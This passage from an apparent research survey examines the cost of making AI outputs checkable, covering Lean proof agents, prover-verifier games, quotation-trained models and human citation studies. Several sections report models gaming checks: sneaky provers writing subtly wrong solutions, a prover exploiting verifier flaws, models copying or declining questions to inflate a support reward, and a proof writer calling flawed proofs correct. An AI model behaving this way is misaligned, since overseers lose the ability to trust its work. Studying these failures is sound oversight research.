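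A third possible cause of the gap is the lack of tools. In most of these tests the model wrote its whole Lean proof without access to the compiler or a way to look up theorem names, which is not how people use Lean. On CAM-Bench, GPT-5.4 proved 11.7% of problems in 32 attempts without tools, but 44.0% when it could read error messages, use Lean tools and revise. Its prose score was between 70% and 84%, so the tools cut its capability tax from 58–72 percentage points to 26–40. With tools it also used about 2 million tokens per problem, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 million for the models without them. Two specialized systems, M2F and Aristotle, had up to eight hours per problem and solved 71.5% and 62.5% of a random sample of 200, close to the range that general models reach in prose.

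### How the LEAP agent builds a proof

LEAP, the agent that Kung and colleagues built, shows how much a good procedure can get out of an unchanged model. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro for every step that needs a language model, with no additional training in Lean, and works as follows:

1. Gemini receives the Lean statement, writes a proof in prose and translates it into Lean. If the compiler reports errors, Gemini revises the proof, with a search tool for finding theorems in Mathlib.
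2. If this fails, Gemini drafts a plan that reduces the goal to several lemmas. The team formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem organizes its work around a similar plan, called a blueprint.
3. Gemini turns the plan into a Lean sketch that proves the goal from the lemmas. The lemmas themselves have no proofs yet, only the placeholder `sorry`. The compiler checks that the goal really does follow from them.
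4. Another call to Gemini reviews the plan and rejects it if the lemmas are irrelevant or no easier than the goal.
5. LEAP adds the lemmas to a graph as new goals. A goal may have several competing plans and needs only one to succeed, but a plan succeeds only when all its lemmas have proofs. If two plans need the same lemma, LEAP proves it once and uses it in both.
6. The process repeats for each unproved lemma, and LEAP backs up to try a different plan when it gets stuck.

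Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided, solved 7 of the 60 problems in Lean-IMO-Bench (12%) within 128 attempts at each. The paper's introduction gives the unaided rate as "under 10%". On a single attempt, the model averaged about 2%. As part of LEAP, the same model solved 42 of the 60 (70%) in two runs. On the 2025 Putnam Competition, an American undergraduate contest in which the median score was 2 out of 120, unaided Gemini solved none of the 12 problems and LEAP solved all of them. Two other agents, Axiom and Numina-Lean-Agent, have also solved all 12.

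Kung and colleagues removed parts of LEAP to see what each contributed. On the Basic set, Gemini solved 36.6% of problems in a single attempt with up to 20 rounds of compiler feedback, against 20.0% in 128 independent attempts without feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specifically for Lean, gained nothing from feedback. Sharing lemmas between plans raised LEAP's score by 10 points on the Basic set, to 83.3%, and by nearly 17 points on the Advanced set, to 56.7%.

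The reviewer in step 4 mattered on the hardest Putnam problem, the only one where the team tested removing it. Without it, LEAP failed in all eight runs. In one failure, the agent created a lemma by expanding the definitions in a goal, then contracted them again to get a second lemma identical to the original goal. The compiler accepted both steps because each was logically valid, and the agent repeated the cycle until its budget ran out.

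The Putnam proofs took 822 minutes and about 28 million tokens in total, with individual problems using between 140,000 and 10 million tokens. The agent recovers capability by using more computation. Two runs of LEAP involve many calls to the model, so comparing them with two ordinary attempts would be misleading.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this procedure separately in *MathCoPilot*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempt 21 problems under two sets of instructions. When the models worked directly from the formal statement, they produced 10 valid Lean proofs in 63 attempts. When they wrote a prose proof first and then translated it, they produced 20. All three models did better with the second method, which applies decoupling to proofs.

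However, six of the ten additional proofs were about differentiation, and neither method produced a valid proof about integrals or series. The result also seems to conflict with the Olympiad test, in which a correct prose proof made no difference. Problem difficulty may explain the conflict, if a plan helps much only when the model can already nearly write the Lean proof. With only 21 problems, the doubling is also a rough estimate.

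### The best models in late 2026

The models in the table all date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have closed the gap on some kinds of problem. Vals AI gives models a problem in prose and an expert-checked Lean statement, then allows up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, test code and submit a proof. By 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had each proved all 100 problems in Vals AI's private test set, and GPT-6 Astra had proved 99. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, had proved 26.

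The benchmark has no prose scores, but a prose score can't exceed 100%, so the tax in correct answers on these problems is at most zero for the three Claude models and at most one point for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 used about 260,000 tokens per problem, which cost about 96 cents. A prose proof would surely need far fewer tokens, so the tax here is in computation rather than capability, and the extra computation costs little.

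Scores at the bottom of the leaderboard may exaggerate how much weaker models lose by having to work in Lean. DeepSeek V4 scored 16%, although nearly every proof it submitted was correct. On most problems it used all 40 of its turns searching and testing, and submitted nothing.

These results cover the easier half of what a user needs, because experts had already chosen problems that Mathlib's definitions could express, translated every problem into Lean, and checked the translations.

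### Statements that compile but mean something else

A user with a question in ordinary language has to trust the Lean statement as well as the proof. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, illustrates the danger with the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The first statement below expresses it, and the second does not:

```lean
theorem faithful (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p
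theorem vacuous  (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The second theorem is about primes equal to 4. There are none, so the theorem is true, and the kernel accepts its two-line proof. Such a theorem is called vacuous because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. The user learns nothing about odd primes from it, but a hurried reader would see a theorem that assumes a number is prime and concludes that it is odd.

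Mathlib's conventions cause subtler errors. Its functions must return a value for every input, so it defines the logarithm of 0 as 0 and the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's translation of a textbook claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Under Mathlib's convention, the set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions, so the Lean statement is false. A vacuous statement is more dangerous than a false one because it is easy to prove, so no failed proof attempts alert anyone to the error.

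To find out how common unfaithful translations are, Zhang and colleagues had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to the compiler and search tools, got 87.2% of its translations to compile, but only 57.7% of the total counted as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. They agreed that 54 were wrong and considered the other 13 faithful, so at least 54 of the agent's 227 translations (about 24%) compiled but were wrong.

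Compiler feedback helps a lot with proofs but is less reliable here. On average, it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 points, but the share that the judges accepted by only 27. A model uses the feedback to make its statement compile, and some of the repairs change what the statement means.

Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, the sole judge, accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced in one attempt without tools, compared with 21% of its own one-shot translations. When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejected translations that had compiled, they classified only 4 as real errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge. In nine cases, Lean could prove that two translations were equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

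The true error rate for the newer models is unknown. Nobody has audited the translations that the judge accepted, Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and the review procedure missed about one in six errors on earlier data. The source textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

More generally, small error rates are hard to measure because, as the translator improves, more of the apparent gap comes from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a model's translations are unfaithful, 79% of the translations the judge rejects will actually be unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that figure falls to 8%.

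Research mathematics is harder to translate faithfully, because a paper depends on definitions and unstated assumptions that build up over many pages. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in November 2026 on tasks from 27 existing Lean projects. The models saw the preceding Lean code and a passage from the paper, and had to write the next definition, theorem statement or proof. Goedel-Prover's theorem statements compiled 78% of the time but matched the project's own statements only 29% of the time.

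Some of the statements rejected as mismatches were faithful to the paper but wouldn't have fitted into the project. Khaitan and colleagues list 17 ways in which careful formalizers depart from a paper, such as adding a hypothesis that the author took for granted, changing how an object is represented or correcting an error in the source. When the team trained the model Qwen3.8-27B on examples of such departures from other projects, its share of matching statements rose from 30% to 39% and its share of completed proofs from 11% to 20%, though slightly fewer of its statements compiled.

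All seven were open models given one attempt and no compiler feedback, so these figures don't indicate what GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 could do. They do show that high scores on textbook statements, which are short and mostly self-contained, may not carry over to research papers.

### Where the library runs out

Some mathematics needs new definitions before it can be translated into Lean, because Mathlib doesn't define the objects involved. When Jiang and colleagues built FATE-X, 38% of its problems needed new definitions, an average of 2.4 each, for concepts that are standard in advanced algebra, such as Gorenstein rings.

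Applied mathematics has larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues also tried MathCoPilot on two theorems about the numerical solution of partial differential equations, which describe waves, heat and fluids. Mathlib did not fully cover the discontinuous Galerkin method the theorems concern or the Sobolev estimates their proofs rely on. Twelve of 20 attempts produced files that Lean accepted, but these files often assumed the hard analysis as axioms and proved only that the conclusion followed from it. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in this limited sense in all six of its attempts. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the file could easily think the whole theorem had been machine-checked.

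Olympiad geometry is awkward in Lean for a different reason. Its concepts are elementary, but Lean lacks specialized tools for reasoning about them. LEAP solved all 30 algebra and number theory problems in Lean-IMO-Bench but only 2 of the 14 geometry problems.

Benchmarks understate this problem because their makers leave out what they can't state properly. For CAM-Bench, Long and colleagues could turn only about 54% of the candidate textbook exercises into self-contained statements ready for Lean, even after repairs, so the Lean scores exclude the rest. Many of the excluded exercises depended on definitions or results from elsewhere in the book that the team's software could not recover.

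Strong provers can supply some of the missing theory. To prove one ProofBench problem in algebraic geometry, Aristotle first wrote about 450 lines of supporting results on dimension. Another specialized system, AlephProver, proved the same problem for $113, more than a hundred times Opus 5.5's average cost per problem. The kernel checks new lemmas like these, but it can't check whether a new definition of a Gorenstein ring matches what algebraists mean by the term. A human expert therefore has to read each missing definition that a model supplies.

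## Training experiments: models rewarded for being checkable

The experiments so far mostly left the model unchanged. An instruction to answer in JSON or Lean affects one response, and a user who doesn't need the check can leave out the instruction. Training changes the model's weights, so it also affects later responses, including those that nobody checks. If training makes the model less accurate, the capability tax may apply to every output.

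Training also makes the checker's mistakes matter more. A developer who rewards a model for passing a check grades many thousands of attempts and reinforces the ones that pass. If some wrong answers pass, the model can learn to produce more of them. A trained model may therefore have become better at showing why it is right, or only at satisfying the checker.

Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, uses "performance tax" to mean the capability a model loses by being aligned. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance, so a model that always needs two attempts where another needs one has a tax of 100%. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

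### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the phrase "legibility tax" in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model to solve grade-school math problems and write its solutions so that a much smaller model could check them. The small model stood in for a human overseeing a more capable AI.

The large model, called the prover, plays two roles depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the small verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. Training goes in rounds:

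1. The verifier starts afresh from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover receives a different set of problems, each with a randomly chosen role, and writes a batch of solutions.
3. The verifier scores the batch, and reinforcement learning adjusts the prover according to the rewards below. The "margin" is how far a solution's score lies above the batch average.

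| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, scored above average | + margin | − margin |
| Wrong, scored above average | − margin | + margin |
| Scored at or below average | −1 | −1 |

Because of the bottom row, the helpful prover gets less reward for a correct solution if the verifier finds it unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

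The sneaky prover's mistakes became much subtler. Early in the second round, one solution to a problem about selling lemonade included a discussion of the word "lemonade" and speculation about pressure from the seller's relatives. By the fourth round, a solution to a problem about two roommates painting 1,150 square feet was clear and orderly. Its only error was dividing 1,150 by 400 square feet per gallon and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. After rounding up, this raised the paint needed from three gallons to four and each roommate's share from $75 to $100.

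### What the human checkers could follow

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with a reward only for correct final answers. According to Kim and Lee's later summary in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), it reached about 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for the helpful prover. The legibility tax was therefore about 20 percentage points.

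The model trained only for correctness wrote increasingly long solutions that worked each problem in several ways, and eventually produced near-gibberish that still ended in the right answer. The OpenAI team gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The decline was steepest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

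The trend reversed with the helpful prover, whose solutions the contractors judged faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end they did about as well as on solutions from the untrained prover, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the trained prover solved substantially more problems than the untrained one. No human had taken part in the game, so training the prover to write for a small model had also made its solutions easier for people to check.

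The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. Contractors apparently caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but that finding comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice or fatigue could have affected the result, and the team calls the pilot potentially flawed.

The 20-point tax may also be an overestimate. The helpful prover had to reason in the same text that the verifier scored, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that separating the reasoning from the scored text might remove much of the tax. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read.

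### Persuading the verifier

In the main experiment, the prover could not gain from persuasion alone because its reward also depended on a known correct answer. In another experiment, the team rewarded the prover only for its verifier score. Its accuracy rose at first, but then it found flaws in the verifier, and its accuracy fell below 20% while its scores stayed high.

The verifier then trained on those failures and became harder to fool. Verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute eventually withstood this attack for the full 8,000 training steps, and the larger ones needed fewer rounds to do so. So a reward for persuasion can teach correctness if the verifier is robust enough, at least against the attacks the team tried. It did not noticeably help human readers, though the only evidence comes from the same flawed pilot.

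The verifier's relative size also mattered in the main game. Training went smoothly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the prover's output degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read.

If provers become more capable while the overseer stays the same, the gap between them may become too wide for this kind of training. But Kirchner and colleagues tuned their settings for only one verifier size, so the failures at the extremes may have come from the settings rather than the gap.

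### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested the separation that the OpenAI team had proposed, which is a trained form of decoupling. They used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, as the prover and a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the verifier. Their method has four steps:

1. A solver trains on math problems with a reward only for the right final answer. Its weights then stay fixed.
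2. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working as a clear step-by-step solution. It must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and it earns more when the verifier finds the rewritten version of a correct answer convincing.
3. A sneaky translator reads the same working and the true answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different answer.
4. The verifier learns to tell right from wrong in both translators' output, and the translators train again against the improved verifier.

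On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model scored 9.6% and the trained solver 57.0%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game, with a single prover, scored 22.3%. The solver and translator together scored 56.9%, one problem fewer than the solver alone. By these figures, the legibility tax fell from 34.7 points with the single prover to 0.1 with the solver and translator.

The figure of 34.7 probably overstates the benefit, because the single prover seems to have learned very little mathematics. It had to write its solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. They also changed several details of the original training method and stopped training after four rounds.

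The near-zero tax is even weaker evidence about legibility. The translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could preserve accuracy by copying one number. Kim and Lee report that the translator was faithful 99.8% of the time, meaning that its final answer matched the solver's. They did not measure whether the intermediate steps supported that answer.

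In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator's solution calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for today and then states "Answer: 168". It leaves out the addition of 42 and 126, which the solver had written out and the untrained translator had kept. The sneaky translator's solution has the same calculation but gives 126 as the answer. Neither solution includes the addition, which is the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

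That is a single sample, and the translator's solutions did generally become shorter and better organized. But Kim and Lee did not test the solutions with human readers, so we don't know whether people can check them more easily. Their experiment does show that a small model can restate answers to grade-school arithmetic problems without changing them.

### GopherCite and verified quotes

A program can check exactly whether a quotation matches its source, but no such check exists for explanations. DeepMind trained GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes a special syntax that marks where a quotation begins. From that point the decoder allows only text that appears in the source, so every quotation is exact.

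An exact quotation can still be irrelevant, so the team also trained for relevance. Human raters judged whether an answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The team trained a smaller model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict the raters' preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. The table shows how often raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported.

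| Version | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, trained on good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Highest-scoring of many answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, declining about 30% of questions | about 90% | about 80% |

Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward helped more than reinforcement learning. On the short questions, the best result came from choosing among 64 answers from a model trained without reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, so extra attempts added less. Declining the questions with the lowest predicted scores raised GopherCite's score further, above the 83.5% that raters gave human-written answers with quotations, though the humans had to answer every question.

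The team then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether supported answers were true. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers against a list of correct and incorrect ones, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

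Some of this gap comes from the quotation requirement itself. Few web pages mention that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote can find little text to support the true answer. Menick and colleagues give a similar example, the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a short passage is unlikely to establish.

GopherCite, which was trained to support its answers with quotations, gave truthful answers 22.4% of the time, compared with 31.0% for its base model when prompted to answer without quotations. But GopherCite's answers were informative far more often (96.9% against 82.2%), and the two models gave answers that were both truthful and informative at nearly the same rate. Quotation training therefore made the model more likely to answer but no more likely to be right. The reward model received only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the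 page, so it could not penalize passages taken out of context.

### Quoting from memory

GopherCite copied from pages it was given, whereas *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2025) trained models to quote Wikipedia passages from memory. The method needs no human ratings. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions, and a program measures what share of each answer's 25-character strings appears in Wikipedia. Training then favours the answer that quotes more over another of similar length.

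Training raised Llama-2-7B's share of matching strings from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those it was trained on and from 26.8% to 41.4% on requests for explanations, which it was not trained on. When the model continued Wikipedia passages, training raised the share from 25.7% to 59.2%. Automatic measures of answer quality barely changed.

Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points on four unrelated benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. These losses are small, but they occurred on tasks where quotation has no use, so they are a kind of capability tax that a prompt would not impose.

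On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose this time, from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. The training never rewarded truth directly, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to Wikipedia's reliability. In one example, the original model said that LeBron James had won the most MVP awards in American basketball, while the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

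Still, the check is much looser than GopherCite's. Twenty-five characters is only four or five words, and the score treats many short fragments the same as one long passage. A false sentence could consist largely of phrases that appear somewhere in Wikipedia. A user would need to check the length of the matching passages and the text that joins them.

### Copying to please the checker

A stronger push towards checkable text can do much more damage. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B questions with relevant passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported, according to a separate model. Copied sentences nearly always pass such a check, so the easiest way to get a high reward is to copy more and write less.

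The model did both, as the table shows for questions from one of their datasets. Accuracy is how often a response contained the expected short answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
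| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs, as in *Verifiable by Design* | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Judged by the reward alone, the model had become almost perfectly reliable, but its accuracy had fallen by 18 points. When penalties made copying less rewarding, the model gamed the reward in other ways. It declined most questions or wrote safe sentences that the question already implied, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Training on preference pairs did less harm, which may help explain why quality held up in the Wikipedia experiment, where the pairs also had to be of similar length.

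Pham and colleagues got better results by changing what the model is rewarded for. A sentence now counts only if the model wrote most of it in its own words and the passages support it, but the question alone does not. Each sentence is also compared with every other sentence the model wrote for that question, so an empty sentence gets no credit for appearing beside good ones. Accuracy stayed at 44.9%. Across five datasets, the share of the model's own sentences that the passages failed to support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and the number of supported ones rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer.

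The team used other checking models, not used in training, to make sure the model had not just learned to pass a different checker. They also had people examine answers from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 250 questions. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

So a reward for supported answers need not reduce accuracy, but this version gives up the easiest check, which is confirming a quotation with a string match. Checking a sentence the model has written in its own words takes a person or another model, which may be wrong. The new reward also discourages the model from declining to answer, even when the passages do not contain the answer.

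### Stronger models

All the models in the quotation experiments after GopherCite had 9 billion parameters or fewer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some evidence on larger ones. It examined 12 open models, most trained mainly to get right answers. The study gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem.

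The more accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its reasoning ranked second from last for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and ranked first for helpfulness. Capability may not be the cause, because developers also trained the models differently. But the pattern fits what Kirchner and colleagues saw when they rewarded correctness alone, and it suggests that stronger models will not become easier to follow by default.

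A far larger model trained to satisfy a verifier did very well. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to grade prose proofs as experts had graded them, then rewarded a proof-writing model for high grades. The verifier could get full reward for giving a flawed proof the correct low grade even if it invented the flaws. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and that model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

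The proof writer tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors in them. Shao and colleagues made 24% of the proof writer's reward depend on how honestly it assessed its own work, so that admitting an error earned more reward than denying it. Mathematicians rather than the verifier graded the final competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam Competition, where the best human score was 90.

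Experts confirmed the proofs, which is good evidence that a learned verifier can teach a strong model to be correct as well as persuasive. Producing the proofs took a lot of computation. For each competition problem, the system kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds.

Shao and colleagues did not train the same model without the verifier for comparison, so their results do not measure the capability tax. The results also do not show that a weaker overseer could follow the proofs. The verifier and the proof writer were versions of the same model, and in the OpenAI experiment, training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that people found hard to read.

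## Human evaluations: quotation against paraphrase and synthesis

Developers can train models to quote their sources, but only readers can judge whether a quotation is useful to them. In the fullest comparison so far, *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 people rated answers ranging from copied text to free writing and checked the answers' citations.

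### From copied text to free writing

Worledge and colleagues define five points by how much a sentence conveys compared with the quotations cited for it. In the table, *u* is the sentence and *Q* is the set of quotations. *Q* ⇒ *u* means that if the quotations are true, the sentence must be true, and *Q* ⇔ *u* means that the reverse also holds. The examples use clause 7 of the invented refund contract.

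| Point | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is the source text | "A customer who cancels at least 14 days before the start receives 80% of the price, less a $30 handling fee." |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains each quotation word for word | The contract provides that a customer "who cancels at least 14 days before the start receives 80% of the price, less a $30 handling fee". |
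| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | If you cancel two weeks or more before the course begins, you get back 80% of what you paid, minus $30 for handling. |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | If you cancel a $400 course 20 days before it begins, you get back $290. |
| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u* | You get back $290, which usually arrives within a week. |

A quotation or a paraphrase conveys the same information as its source. An entailed sentence conveys no more than the source, though it may drop details or include a step of reasoning, such as the arithmetic here. An abstractive sentence may add unsourced claims, such as how soon the money arrives. A string match can check the wording of the first two kinds, but somebody has to compare meanings to check the others.

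### The study

The team first surveyed 200 people, evenly divided among four generations, about where they would look for answers. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions. They valued the variety of sources and knowing where an answer came from. They liked chatbots for convenience and for answers that fitted their situation.

The main study compared seven systems, five of which worked from the same source material. The extractive system returned passages of about 1,000 characters. For the quoted system, GPT-4 answered in word-for-word quotations from those passages, and the team kept whichever of ten versions had the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote the quoted answer in three ways, by rewording it (paraphrased), making it more concise (entailed) or adding information (abstractive).

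In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's software then looked for supporting passages. The seventh was Google's Gemini chatbot with its "double-check" feature, as it worked in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions came from four sets: real Google searches, similar searches with "Explain to a third-grader" in front, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and medical questions from consumers. Raters scored each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3 with the citations hidden. They also judged whether each sentence's citations supported everything in it, and the team timed these judgements.

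As outputs became more abstractive, perceived utility rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. The table, calculated from the team's counts of citation failures, shows where citation support was lost.

| System | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported | Sentences cited but not fully supported |
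|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-4, sources found afterwards | 34 | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 14% |

The large fall in support comes from the system that wrote first and looked for sources later. Support was only 5 points lower for entailed answers than for quoted ones. However, failures in the quoted answers were easier to notice, because about two thirds were sentences with no citation. In entailed answers, most failures were sentences whose citations supported only part of the claim, which a reader can discover only by checking the citations.

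The 200% figure is hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 3, a score can rise by 200% only if every answer goes from the lowest mark to the highest, so the team must have rescaled the marks before calculating the percentage. The baseline was also a list of raw passages averaging 236 words. Quoted answers scored much higher than this baseline, and about three quarters of the quoted answers sampled got the top mark for utility.

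Rewording a quoted answer without changing its content added more than 40% to the checking time per sentence. The threefold increase was again for GPT-4 with sources found afterwards, which had about three citations per cited sentence. Time per sentence may overstate the extra work of checking a whole answer, though. The raters saw 1,381 sentences from quoted answers and 776 from entailed ones. If both sets came from the same number of answers, a whole entailed answer is quicker to check when each of its sentences takes less than 1.8 times as long as a quoted one.

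### Which questions suffer most from quotation

The team examined the quoted answers that missed the top mark for utility and classified the reasons, with some answers falling into several categories.

| Questions | Quoted answers below the top mark | Commonest reason | Where utility improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 31% | Too long (38%) | By the entailed point |
| Explain to a third-grader | 28% | Unsuitable style (72%) | At both the paraphrased and entailed points |
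| Several facts combined | 26% | Too long (63%), no conclusion drawn (53%) | At the entailed point |
| Medical advice | 19% | Too long (80%) | At the entailed point |

Answers to Google searches did worst overall, but about half of their failures happened because the system found poor sources or overlooked the answer in good ones. Excluding those failures, at least 25% of the answers that combined facts and 23% of the simplified ones fell short, compared with 17% for medical advice and 15% for Google searches. Quotation therefore hurts simplification and multi-step reasoning most, though not by a wide margin.

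One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four accurate facts about the films and their directors but did not state the conclusion, and paraphrasing those facts did not help. The entailed answer began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British. For a question about the Episcopal Church, meant for a third-grader, the quotations contained "synodical" and "bicameral", and paraphrasing them was enough to make the answer readable.

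When a quoted answer missed the top mark for utility, its paraphrased version received that mark 65% of the time and its entailed version 90% of the time. Some of that gain would probably appear even if people rated the same quoted answers again, because the comparison includes only quoted answers that missed the top mark the first time.

Quoted answers also contained three misleading citations out of 1,383, all of which took words out of context. One quoted a statement about property rights in India that was an option in a multiple-choice question.

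All these scores describe 2024 systems, and the raters judged how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was true. A stronger model should find better passages and support its own wording more reliably, but it still can't quote a "No" that no source contains. A rule that allows only quotations will therefore give up more usefulness as entailed answers become more reliable. Worledge and colleagues also doubt that better models will automatically be easier to check, since people will ask them harder questions.

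### Earlier evidence of the trade-off

Earlier research on automatic summaries found the same trade-off. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues trained four versions of a summarizer on examples that copied different amounts from their sources. On news headlines, the version that copied least took 50% of its words from the article, and human judges found it faithful 72% of the time. For the version that copied most, the figures were 87% and 89%. A system can therefore seem more accurate just by copying more, and Ladhak and colleagues found that this explained most of the gains from two published methods for improving faithfulness.

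The trade-off could be improved, however, by choosing among the four versions of each headline. If someone who knew the judges' verdicts had picked the least copied faithful version each time, 98% of the headlines would have been faithful, with only 64% of words copied. A trained selector achieved a small part of that gain. Its headlines contained less copied text than an ordinary summarizer's (65% of words against 76%) and were about as faithful.

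*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Systems whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations (correlation −0.96).

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on the average scores of just four products, whose utility ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the correlation arises because the systems with the most accurate citations copied more from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely followed two pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but it didn't answer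 the question. YouChat gave a relevant answer with no citations.

Copying also worked better than Liu and colleagues had expected. Many debate questions had a web page listing the arguments on each side, so a system could give a balanced answer by copying that page. Citation quality was lowest on essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, which seldom have a ready-made answer online. Liu and colleagues did not think the trade-off was unavoidable.

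### Whether readers use the evidence

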